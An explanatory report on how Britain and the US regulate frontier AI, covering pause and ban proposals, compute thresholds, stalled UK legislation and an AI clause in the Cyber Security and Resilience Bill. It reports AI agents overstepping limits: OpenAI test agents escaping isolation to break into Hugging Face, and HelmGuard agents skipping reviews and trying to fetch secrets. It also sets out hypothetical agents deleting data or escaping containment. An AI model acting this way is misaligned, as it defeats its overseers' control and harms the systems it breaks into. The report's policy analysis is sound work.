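# How the UK and the US regulate frontier AI, and the calls to pause or ban it

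## What is frontier AI, and who can regulate it in each country?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the best model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A week later the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, guided by non-statutory principles.

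Neither Britain nor the United States has since adopted a general pause. The British government has become much more worried. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called for four international guardrails and asked companies to be open about their work, but it announced no halt. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Both countries regulate lightly. Britain relies on principles, sector regulators and a well-funded testing institute, while the US combines executive orders and voluntary accords with binding laws in some states. Most people who want stricter regulation are outside both governments.

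### The terms

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. The term also covers agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a long task without anyone approving each step. Frontier AI is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A phone app that fills in the background of a photograph is generative AI but not frontier AI.

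The words "at a given time" make a statute hard to draft. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now several generations behind. A law that named a model or a particular skill would be out of date within a year or two.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. It remains hypothetical, and Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, noted in October that no country had a law specifically about it. The bills that would create one each define superintelligence differently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists some of the bill's criteria: the ability to accelerate AI research, get into secured systems without authorization,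 and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models already do some version of the first two, so on a loose reading the bill would cover models that companies have already built. Its coverage depends on whether a system must meet all the criteria or only some of them, and how well.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who asked in 1965 what would happen if a machine became good enough at designing machines to speed up its own development, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reserves the term for full automation, with no human needed. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the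 partial version, in which companies hand over a growing share of research work to their models.

The partial version is well under way. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from UK AISI's leaders to the prime minister, Claude models did the main part of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the research priorities, and Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of a new model. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own internal estimates. Even so, UK AISI told the prime minister that the full version "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

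### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in mid-2026 gave legislators concrete examples of what had been an abstract worry about AI agents. In June, an AI agent entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorization. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

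In the July case, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI describes the intrusion as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Two models took part, and one of them, a research model that OpenAI used only internally, was responsible for much of the activity.

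Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded the complete records. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, quoted him calling the incident "the first autonomous agent cyberattack", although the Medicare intrusion had happened a month earlier. Shah also reported analysts' view that human error probably played a large part, since OpenAI had not fully isolated its test environment. That seems fair, but a government has to plan for companies that make mistakes. By October, Breese also cited reports that American laboratories' agents had attacked government bodies in the US and Canada.

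The cyberattack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November seems to be a different kind of case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled it, which suggests that people used AI to carry it out. The Associated Press reported that the authorities did not yet know who was behind it.

### Where a rule can apply

A government can step in at four points: when a company trains a model, when the company uses it internally, when the company releases it, and when someone uses it for a particular purpose.

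A rule on training governs the computing run that creates the model. The pause that the 2023 letter asked for would be a rule of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover systems already on the market or all AI research. The letter also asked for measures that would apply at release and use, including watermarks on AI output and liability for harm that AI causes.

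Internal use is everything a company does with a model inside its own organisation: testing it, writing code with it, building the next model with it. Until recently, few people thought of this as a separate matter for regulation. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why it is one, because a law that applied only from release would not have covered the research model. Such a law could also miss much other internal use. According to Inc. Russia's account of UK AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them.

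A model is released when outsiders get access to it. A company can later withdraw a model that it offers through its own website or paid interface, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because other people will already have copies. Any check on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

The last point at which governments can regulate AI is when it is used, and British ministers chose this point in 2023. They reasoned that risk depends on context. In the white paper's example, asking a chatbot to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice. Regulating use works well for harms that arise in a hospital or a bank, but badly for those that arise in the laboratory.

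The earlier a rule applies, the more harm it can prevent, but the less anyone knows about the model. Before training, even the developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. Once people are using it, there is plenty of evidence, but the model may already have caused harm.

What a rule requires can be decided separately from where it applies. A ban is a prohibition with no end date, though a later decision may lift it. A pause is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A duty before release allows the developer to release a model once it has taken a required step, such as submitting the model to an outside test.

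Some proposals have features of both a pause and a ban. The Future of Life Institute's later Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for a prohibition that should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. "Ban" describes this better than "conditional pause", because meeting the conditions would only permit somebody to end the prohibition, not end it automatically. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Companies can also impose pauses on themselves. In the week of 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to build successors, which is a pause on one kind of internal use. Ta Nea pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days.

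### The training compute threshold

All of these rules must define which models they cover, and the 2023 letter shows why that is difficult. Its text refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the institute's FAQs refer to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test. Outsiders could not have applied either test, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computation used to train it.

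Legislators have mostly settled on a training compute threshold, meaning that the law applies when training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act uses a tenth of that for its strictest tier of general-purpose models.

A developer can work out its position from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a fragment of text a little shorter than an average English word. The usual approximation is:

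operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

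If a single AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable round figure for chips widely used in 2024, a cluster of 25,000 would need about 10 million seconds, or roughly 116 days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Crossing it therefore takes a deliberate effort and a large computing facility.

The measure is attractive because a company knows the figure before it starts training, whereas it can test capability only afterwards. But compute is a crude measure of danger. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction, so a trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time would come out at about 10^25 on the same data and fall outside the law. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, and the formula leaves out the compute used to run the model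 after training. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models. It will also cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

### Who holds power in Britain

British ministers set policy, control the budget and propose most legislation. They cannot impose new legal duties on an AI company unless an Act of Parliament authorises it, but they can ask companies to act voluntarily. Burnham rang Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on the last weekend of November, and he has set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

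The UK Parliament can pass any law, and no court can strike down an Act. A government with a solid majority in the House of Commons usually gets its bills through, so in practice a small group of ministers decides whether Britain regulates frontier AI. So far they have decided against it. Other members can press them, and after the Hugging Face intrusion a parliamentary committee wrote to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements.

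Sector regulators handle the day-to-day regulation of AI in the UK. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, including banks that use frontier models, and Ofcom covers broadcasting and online safety. Each has only the powers that its own statute gives it, and the white paper added no new AI regulator. No regulator is responsible for assessing how dangerous a frontier model is while a laboratory is still training it and has not yet offered it to anyone.

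### Who holds power in the United States

Power to regulate AI is much more divided in the US. The president can change policy overnight by issuing executive orders to federal agencies, but an order cannot create a new duty for private companies unless an existing statute supports it, and the next president can revoke it. Agencies also act under existing statutes. For example, the Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced chips, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress would have to pass a law to create a new nationwide regime for frontier AI. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate if opponents try to block them, and the president can veto what passes. From January 2027 the Democrats will control Congress while Trump, a Republican, holds the White House, and for that reason Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing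 of any federal law uncertain.

The 50 states can regulate AI without waiting for Congress, because each has a general power to legislate for the safety of its residents. California's laws reach the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there.

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The effect depends on how Congress words the statute. Suppose California required a safety report every three months and a new federal statute required one every year. Under full preemption, California's rule would no longer apply, and companies would file only the yearly report. Under floor preemption, the federal rule would displace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force, so companies would still have to file quarterly reports in California. An executive order can preempt state law only if it is based on an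 Act of Congress.

A state-law moratorium is a more drastic form of preemption that freezes the states' AI laws for some period. It is different from the "moratorium" that the 2023 letter called for, which was a government freeze on training AI if the laboratories would not stop by themselves.

### How far British law reaches

Most frontier developers are American, which limits what Britain could achieve by legislating. The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English courts over the training of an image generator. Breese recounts that by the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its claim. The case concerned copyright, but a British rule on training or internal use would face the same obstacle. Parliament could claim authority over a training run in Texas, but that authority would be hard to enforce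 against a company whose chips, staff and money are all in America.

Britain has more leverage over release and use, because it can set conditions for selling to British customers. It also has some power over what happens within its borders, including at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, though an American parent owns the company. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in early December that Britain failed to build the last wave of technology and is now "beholden to companies elsewhere", as LBC reported in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. This dependence probably explains much of Burnham's preference for an international agreement, which he hopes to secure when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

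## How does Britain regulate frontier AI without an AI law?

Britain regulates AI mostly through laws that Parliament passed for other purposes. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out how it wanted the regulators who enforce those laws to handle AI. Conservative ministers wrote the paper, and Labour has kept its approach since taking office in July 2024.

### The white paper's approach

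The white paper centres on five principles. An AI system should be safe, secure and robust, and those responsible for it should keep checking for risks as long as it is in use. It should be appropriately transparent and explainable, so that people can find out when an organisation is using AI and, where it matters, how the system reached its answer. It should be fair, which covers unlawful discrimination and unfair treatment of consumers. Someone should be clearly accountable for it. People it harms should be able to contest the outcome, which the white paper calls "contestability and redress". Ministers said they were creating no new rights or routes to redress, so an injured person has only the claims the law already provided.

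The principles can conflict. To check whether a lending algorithm treats ethnic groups fairly, a bank may need to know its customers' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. Ministers left each regulator to judge how to resolve such conflicts.

Ministers also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They would not label a whole sector high-risk, because risk varies too much within it. Software that spots scratches on machinery in a power station, for example, is fairly harmless. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Regulators had told ministers that risk assessments should also count what people lose when AI goes unused, for instance in healthcare.

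The argument for relying on existing regulators was that AI's risks depend on how it is used, so the people who understand each use should regulate it. Ministers thought that a new AI regulator covering every sector would cause confusion and probably clash with the existing expert bodies.

Ministers gave a central team inside government the job of looking at the economy as a whole. It would keep a register of AI risks, including unlikely but very severe ones such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence. It would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, watch for new developments, check whether the policy was working, advise businesses and the public, support trials of new products, and keep British policy compatible with other countries' rules. The team could advise regulators and ministers, but it had no power to give companies orders.

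Ministers put none of this in statute. They feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and be slow to adapt as the technology changed, and they wanted more evidence before legislating. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but Parliament has not enacted one. The duty would have required regulators to show that they had considered each principle, though not to act on it. Some regulators had complained that without such a duty they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles.

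In the white paper, ministers also accepted that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. They raised the idea of a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But they judged that it was too early for specific action, and that placing too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation.

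### One model, two users

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model, and two British organisations pay for access to it. A bank uses it to answer customers' questions, and an employer uses it to score job applications. The model has two faults that neither organisation knows about. It sometimes misstates the bank's charges in a confident tone, and it gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, who are more often women.

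A customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she can repay her mortgage early without a charge. It wrongly tells her that she can, and she loses £3,000 by doing so. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and its rules require banks to communicate clearly and avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. The bank is responsible for the answer even though software wrote it. The regulator can investigate the bank, fine it and restrict its use of the chatbot, and the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

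If the employer rejects a well-qualified woman, she can bring a claim in an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. Even if nobody meant to discriminate, a screening method that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, can also investigate the employer. So can the Information Commissioner's Office, because data protection law gives people safeguards when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them.

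So far the system works much as ministers intended. The Financial Conduct Authority knows more about mortgages than a general AI regulator would, and employment tribunals have decades of experience with discrimination.

But nobody has made the developer fix the model. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the developer is not one. The Treasury can bring a supplier under the financial regulators' oversight if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system, but a chatbot that misquotes mortgage charges is unlikely to do that. The discrimination claim is against the employer, who turned the applicant down. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask how the developer used personal data in training, and the Competition and Markets Authority can examine its market power, but neither is responsible for checking what the model can do or how reliably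 it does it. The bank and the employer might recover something from the developer if their contracts allow it. If a hospital uses the same model, none of these regulators has a duty to warn it.

The UK government described a very similar case in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. A fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The model learned from biased employment records, and a rejected candidate sues. The law usually puts liability on the last organisation in the chain, here the accountancy firm, occasionally on the one immediately above it, the toolmaker, and rarely on the model's developer. A firm may not want to buy an AI product if it will have to pay for somebody else's mistake, so officials presented this as a barrier to adoption, which would make the gap bad for growth as well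 as safety.

### The conditions for a law

By the time of that response, ministers had stopped defending the gap as permanent. They wrote that developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", their term for frontier models, had the least clear legal responsibilities and were least covered by existing regulation, while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risk. They also acknowledged that the incentives of companies competing to release stronger models might not match the public good, and concluded that some mandatory measures would "ultimately be required" in every country.

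The response outlined a possible law. It would cover only the few companies that develop the most powerful models, identified by a threshold that combined training compute with capability tests and changed over time. Duties could include openness about training data, risk management and corporate governance standards. Ministers left some questions open, including when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

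They would not legislate yet, however. They wanted to be satisfied on four points:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and the government had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risk.
- The government was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.
- Mandatory measures would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

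Ministers had practically answered their own question about existing legal powers by writing, in the same document, that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the most powerful models. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which began in OpenAI's testing, gives ministers good reason to doubt that existing safeguards and voluntary measures are adequate.

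The condition about innovation is much harder to meet. Ministers must be confident about a law's effects before they have tried it, so a government that doesn't want to legislate can always say it isn't confident yet.

### Labour's pledge

Ministers planned to publish an update on these duties by the end of 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. The Conservatives lost the general election that July.

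Labour's election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Computer Weekly. It also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules and approve new products faster. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in February 2024 that he wanted a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data.

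The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, came on 17 July 2024. Many had predicted an AI bill, Euronews (2024) reported. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 bills in the programme, none of them an AI bill. Labour's manifesto had said it would introduce binding regulation, but *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024) said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models.

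The government kept delaying the bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they would delay it by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass, because musicians, writers and publishers were already fighting the AI companies over the use of their work in training.

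By October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, was no longer talking about delaying a bill. He told an event at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese. Labour had kept its promise to speed up approvals, opening the Regulatory Innovation Office within months of the election, but frontier developers still had no new duties.

### The turn to growth

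In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. It called for public computing capacity for AI research to grow twentyfold by 2030, and for "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and power connections more quickly. In 2023 ministers had asked regulators to apply five principles about risk. Under the plan, the same regulators would also have to report each year on what they had done to enable growth through AI.

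This policy also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Alongside the white paper, the Conservative government announced £2 million for an AI sandbox trial. Ministers pointed to the Financial Conduct Authority's existing sandbox, which had worked with more than 800 businesses and cut their time to market by an estimated 40% on average. At that stage they preferred to give firms tailored advice and leave the rules as they were. In October 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, went further and proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which the government would relax particular rules for a limited period.

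Sandboxes may well be useful to a company that has to satisfy three regulators with a new diagnostic tool. They are of little relevance to frontier development, because they can only relax existing rules and Britain has no AI law.

Kendall was also responsible for the Regulating for Growth Bill. Frank Hansen wrote in the left-wing magazine Chartist in autumn 2026 that Labour had abandoned its manifesto pledge for this much weaker arrangement. He criticises the government and wants Burnham to return to the pledge, but the order of events supports his account. Ministers found time for a bill about regulation and growth but have not produced the promised bill about frontier developers.

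Hansen argues that the Tech Prosperity Deal committed Britain politically to the policy. Starmer and Trump signed the deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It is a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it is not legally binding. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time. In December 2025 the US suspended work on the deal over other trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax.

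The deal gave ministers something to lose if they passed an AI law, though it does not forbid one. The suspension showed that Washington was prepared to use technology cooperation as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Hansen suspects that large American companies may have captured British policy. The evidence fits a simpler explanation equally well, that a government short of economic growth did not want to annoy the country and companies offering to invest.

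### Do the reasons for delay hold up?

Waiting for more evidence was reasonable in March 2023, when GPT-4 was two weeks old. The case for waiting is much weaker now, because UK AISI has been testing frontier models since its first year and there have been real incidents to study. The concern that a law would soon be out of date remains more convincing, since any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. But in 2024 ministers proposed a way to address this, with a threshold that would change.

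Staying in step with Washington is a different kind of reason not to pass an AI law, because it has no bearing on whether a law would make anyone safer. It is still a serious reason, because Britain depends so much on American companies, but it is weaker because California already imposes some binding rules on them.

In October 2026, Narayan argued that Britain doesn't need a law because it has in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, Narayan said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

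John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told her that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on other people's work without a licence can infringe their copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim by the owners and is unlikely to be a crime. A developer that licensed all its data, or used its own, could lawfully train any model, however dangerous. Copyright law wasn't designed to make AI safe, and the government consulted in late 2024 on loosening it.

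The infrastructure argument is odd coming from a government that is trying to attract data centres, because if its growth policy succeeds, Britain will have more of the infrastructure Narayan says it lacks. Neither argument applies to models that companies train in America and sell to British customers, which is how most frontier models reach Britain.

Burnham proposes a global code on AI, to follow from Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. Hansen doubts that this can be done, because the G20 decides by consensus and any one member can block an agreement. On the day Burnham announced the plan, Trump announced a voluntary accord under which the leading American companies would police themselves. An international agreement would deal with the limits on Britain's reach better than a British statute could, but a statute needs only a parliamentary majority, which Labour already has.

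Critics usually say that oversight is fragmented and begins only after a company has deployed a model. Hansen makes both complaints and cites Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which in September 2026 called the framework "entirely unfit for purpose". I think the complaint about fragmentation is the weaker one when the harm belongs to one sector. A mortgage customer is better off with a regulator that understands mortgages, and coordination between regulators can solve much of the rest. The white paper describes an insurer that held back a new pricing system because it couldn't work out which rules applied, and joint guidance from the regulators would help with that.

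No regulator oversees frontier development, so better coordination would not help with the complaint about timing. Ministers accepted most of this in 2024, when they wrote that existing rules often apply to the organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to find or reduce the risks. Data protection and copyright law are exceptions, since both can apply to training. But if a laboratory in London ran a test like OpenAI's tomorrow, no British regulator would be responsible for checking beforehand that the test environment was properly isolated.

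### What the government pays for

The government does spend money on these risks. The week before the autumn 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed the AI measures the chancellor, John Healey, was about to announce. The main items add up to about £620 million.

Two-thirds of that, £415 million, is for security. A biosecurity programme gets £165 million, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. UK AISI gets an additional £120 million for testing and research. A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure gets £70 million, and a "National Cyber Shield", which includes early work on another regulatory sandbox, gets £60 million.

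Most of the rest is industrial policy. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, gets £60 million more, and a linked scheme to buy research and development from such companies gets another £60 million. Smaller sums go to chip design, local partnerships, a prize for useful applications, and an institute that studies the economic effects of AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models at the biosecurity laboratory. The credits may help the laboratory do very valuable work. They also mean that two of the companies a frontier AI law would regulate are helping to supply the government's own defences.

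The list has no money for a regulator of AI developers or for the existing regulators. In February 2024 the Conservatives had set aside £10 million to improve those regulators' AI skills. The new list has twelve times that amount for UK AISI, which cannot order a company to change a model.

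## What would change if Parliament legislated?

The closest thing to an AI law now before Parliament is a proposed clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power networks and water companies, to protect their computer systems. The government proposed the clause in October 2026. A month later a Commons committee went much further, asking for a dedicated AI act and a regulator that could halt the training of a model.

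### The bill before the AI clause

Under the 2018 rules, operators must secure their networks and report serious incidents to the regulator for their sector. The bill extends these duties to more organisations. In a July debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that data centres above a certain size would count as essential services. The bill also covers companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances and the larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT and have deep access to their systems.

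Regulators would also gain the power to designate critical suppliers, which are companies that an essential service depends on so heavily that they should have security duties of their own. Organisations covered by the bill would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, both to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

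Ministers did not at first want special rules for AI in the bill. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed an amendment on incident reporting (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system a relevant factor, even if somebody had prevented the damage. The minister resisted it, arguing that the bill should apply whatever the technology.

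### What the AI clause does

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to Parliament on 12 October, said the government was considering how the bill could better address loss of control over AI, for example by finding a way to identify and report near misses. The government tabled its amendment a week later. The aim is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, the rules they make under powers in an Act.

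The power lets the government gather information only when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, according to *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC by Jack Miller. Miller, who works at a company called HelmGuard, thinks the clause is too weak because "you can't lose oversight you never had". A business that let an agent run unwatched from the first day might argue that the clause did not apply.

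The words "or control" probably cover most such cases. If an agent deletes a database against its instructions, its owner has lost control of it whether or not anyone was watching. A harder case is an agent that does damage while staying within the permissions its owner carelessly gave it. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and Miller reports that the minister said he might have to write to her.

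Peers added the clause to the bill, and MPs have since debated it. Once both Houses agree on the wording, the bill needs only Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, to become law. The AI power will probably take longer to come into use because of the consultation and secondary legislation.

### Does it reach AI companies everywhere?

Elle Smith's UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She says ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, and could impose sanctions on a company that refused. The bill as introduced in November 2025 already allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches by regulated organisations.

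Smith's and Miller's accounts mostly fit together, though they seem to describe different laws. Smith discusses whom ministers' powers would cover, and Miller discusses when ministers could use them. A power without geographical limits can still be narrow if ministers can use it only after an agent has caused an incident in a British essential service. Similarly, air accident investigators can question a foreign manufacturer about its engine after a crash in Britain, but they do not approve the engine's design.

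"Regulate" is too strong a word for the power to investigate, because demanding information or tests after an incident is a much weaker power than licensing a developer or stopping a release.

Smith also says a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company uses its AI model, or a product built on its open-weight model. Designation would matter more to a developer than an occasional investigation, because it brings continuing duties. But a regulator has to designate each supplier. Under the bill as introduced, it can do so only if the supplier deals directly with the provider of the essential service and a failure in the supplier's systems could cause significant disruption.

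A developer could meet that test if it sold model access to a power network that relied on the model to operate. It is harder to see how the developer of an open-weight model could meet it if the network had downloaded a copy from somebody else and the developer had never heard of the network.

Smith has a better case about scrutiny. The government introduced the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. The breadth of the power depends partly on rules that ministers have yet to write, and Parliament can reject such secondary legislation but can hardly ever amend it. The power looks modest so far, but a company in California could reasonably want to see the rules before concluding that it is.

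### A hospital supplier and a laboratory

In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for several London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. Suppose an AI agent caused similar disruption by accident. A pathology company uses the agent to maintain its servers, and the agent deletes a database it mistakes for a duplicate. The hospitals get no test results for two days.

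If a regulator had designated the company as a critical supplier, the company would have to give notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The government could then use the AI clause, since the agent had acted outside its instructions and disrupted an essential service. It could ask what permissions the agent had, what the agent did before the deletion and whether anyone was supervising it. If Smith is right about testing, the government could also require tests from the model's developer to find out whether the model tends to make this mistake. The results would matter to any other hospital supplier running the same model.

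Without designation, the hospitals would probably be the only regulated organisations involved, and they would know little about how their supplier had set up its agent. Either way, the clause is a way to find out what happened and gives the patients no new claim to compensation.

Now suppose a laboratory in London is testing an unreleased model. An agent gets out of the test environment and tries to log in to another company's server, but a firewall blocks it. The clause would not apply, because the laboratory is not an essential service and the agent has not disrupted one. Miller says near misses are reported voluntarily, if at all. The laboratory may rent space in a large data centre that the bill covers, but the operator's duty is to protect the data centre's own networks, which probably does not extend to checking a tenant's experiments.

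The clause might not have covered even the Hugging Face intrusion, which Miller says is widely seen as the reason for it. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but they broke into a platform for AI developers, not a British hospital or power company.

The weakness matters because near misses can give warning before anyone is hurt. Miller writes that when HelmGuard began to monitor its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences blocked the attempt. The behaviour appeared 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally have looked.

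A compulsory reporting rule would need careful drafting, though, because laboratories provoke bad behaviour on purpose. A test of whether a model will try to escape should produce some attempts, and a regulator would learn very little from a report of every one. The duty could instead cover only cases where an agent got past a barrier the developer was relying on. The London laboratory would then have to report its agent's escape from the test environment, even though the firewall prevented any damage.

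### *Guardrails for Growth*

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But MPs also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking up.

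The committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The AI clause would help with three of them at most, and only in part.

| Weakness the committee identified | Would the AI clause help? |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | No |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Partly, after an incident, if Smith is right about testing |
| No independent check on developers' safety claims | Partly, on the same condition |
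| Too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment | No |
| No compulsory, independently checked safety assessment before deployment of high-risk systems | No |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Partly, for incidents in essential services |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | No |
| Too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse | No |
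| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | No |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No |

The proposed bill would create a new regulator, separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. It could act while a company was still developing a system. In the London laboratory's case, it could stop the tests until the company had shown that the environment was properly isolated. This would pause one company's work because of a specific risk, whereas the 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to stop at once.

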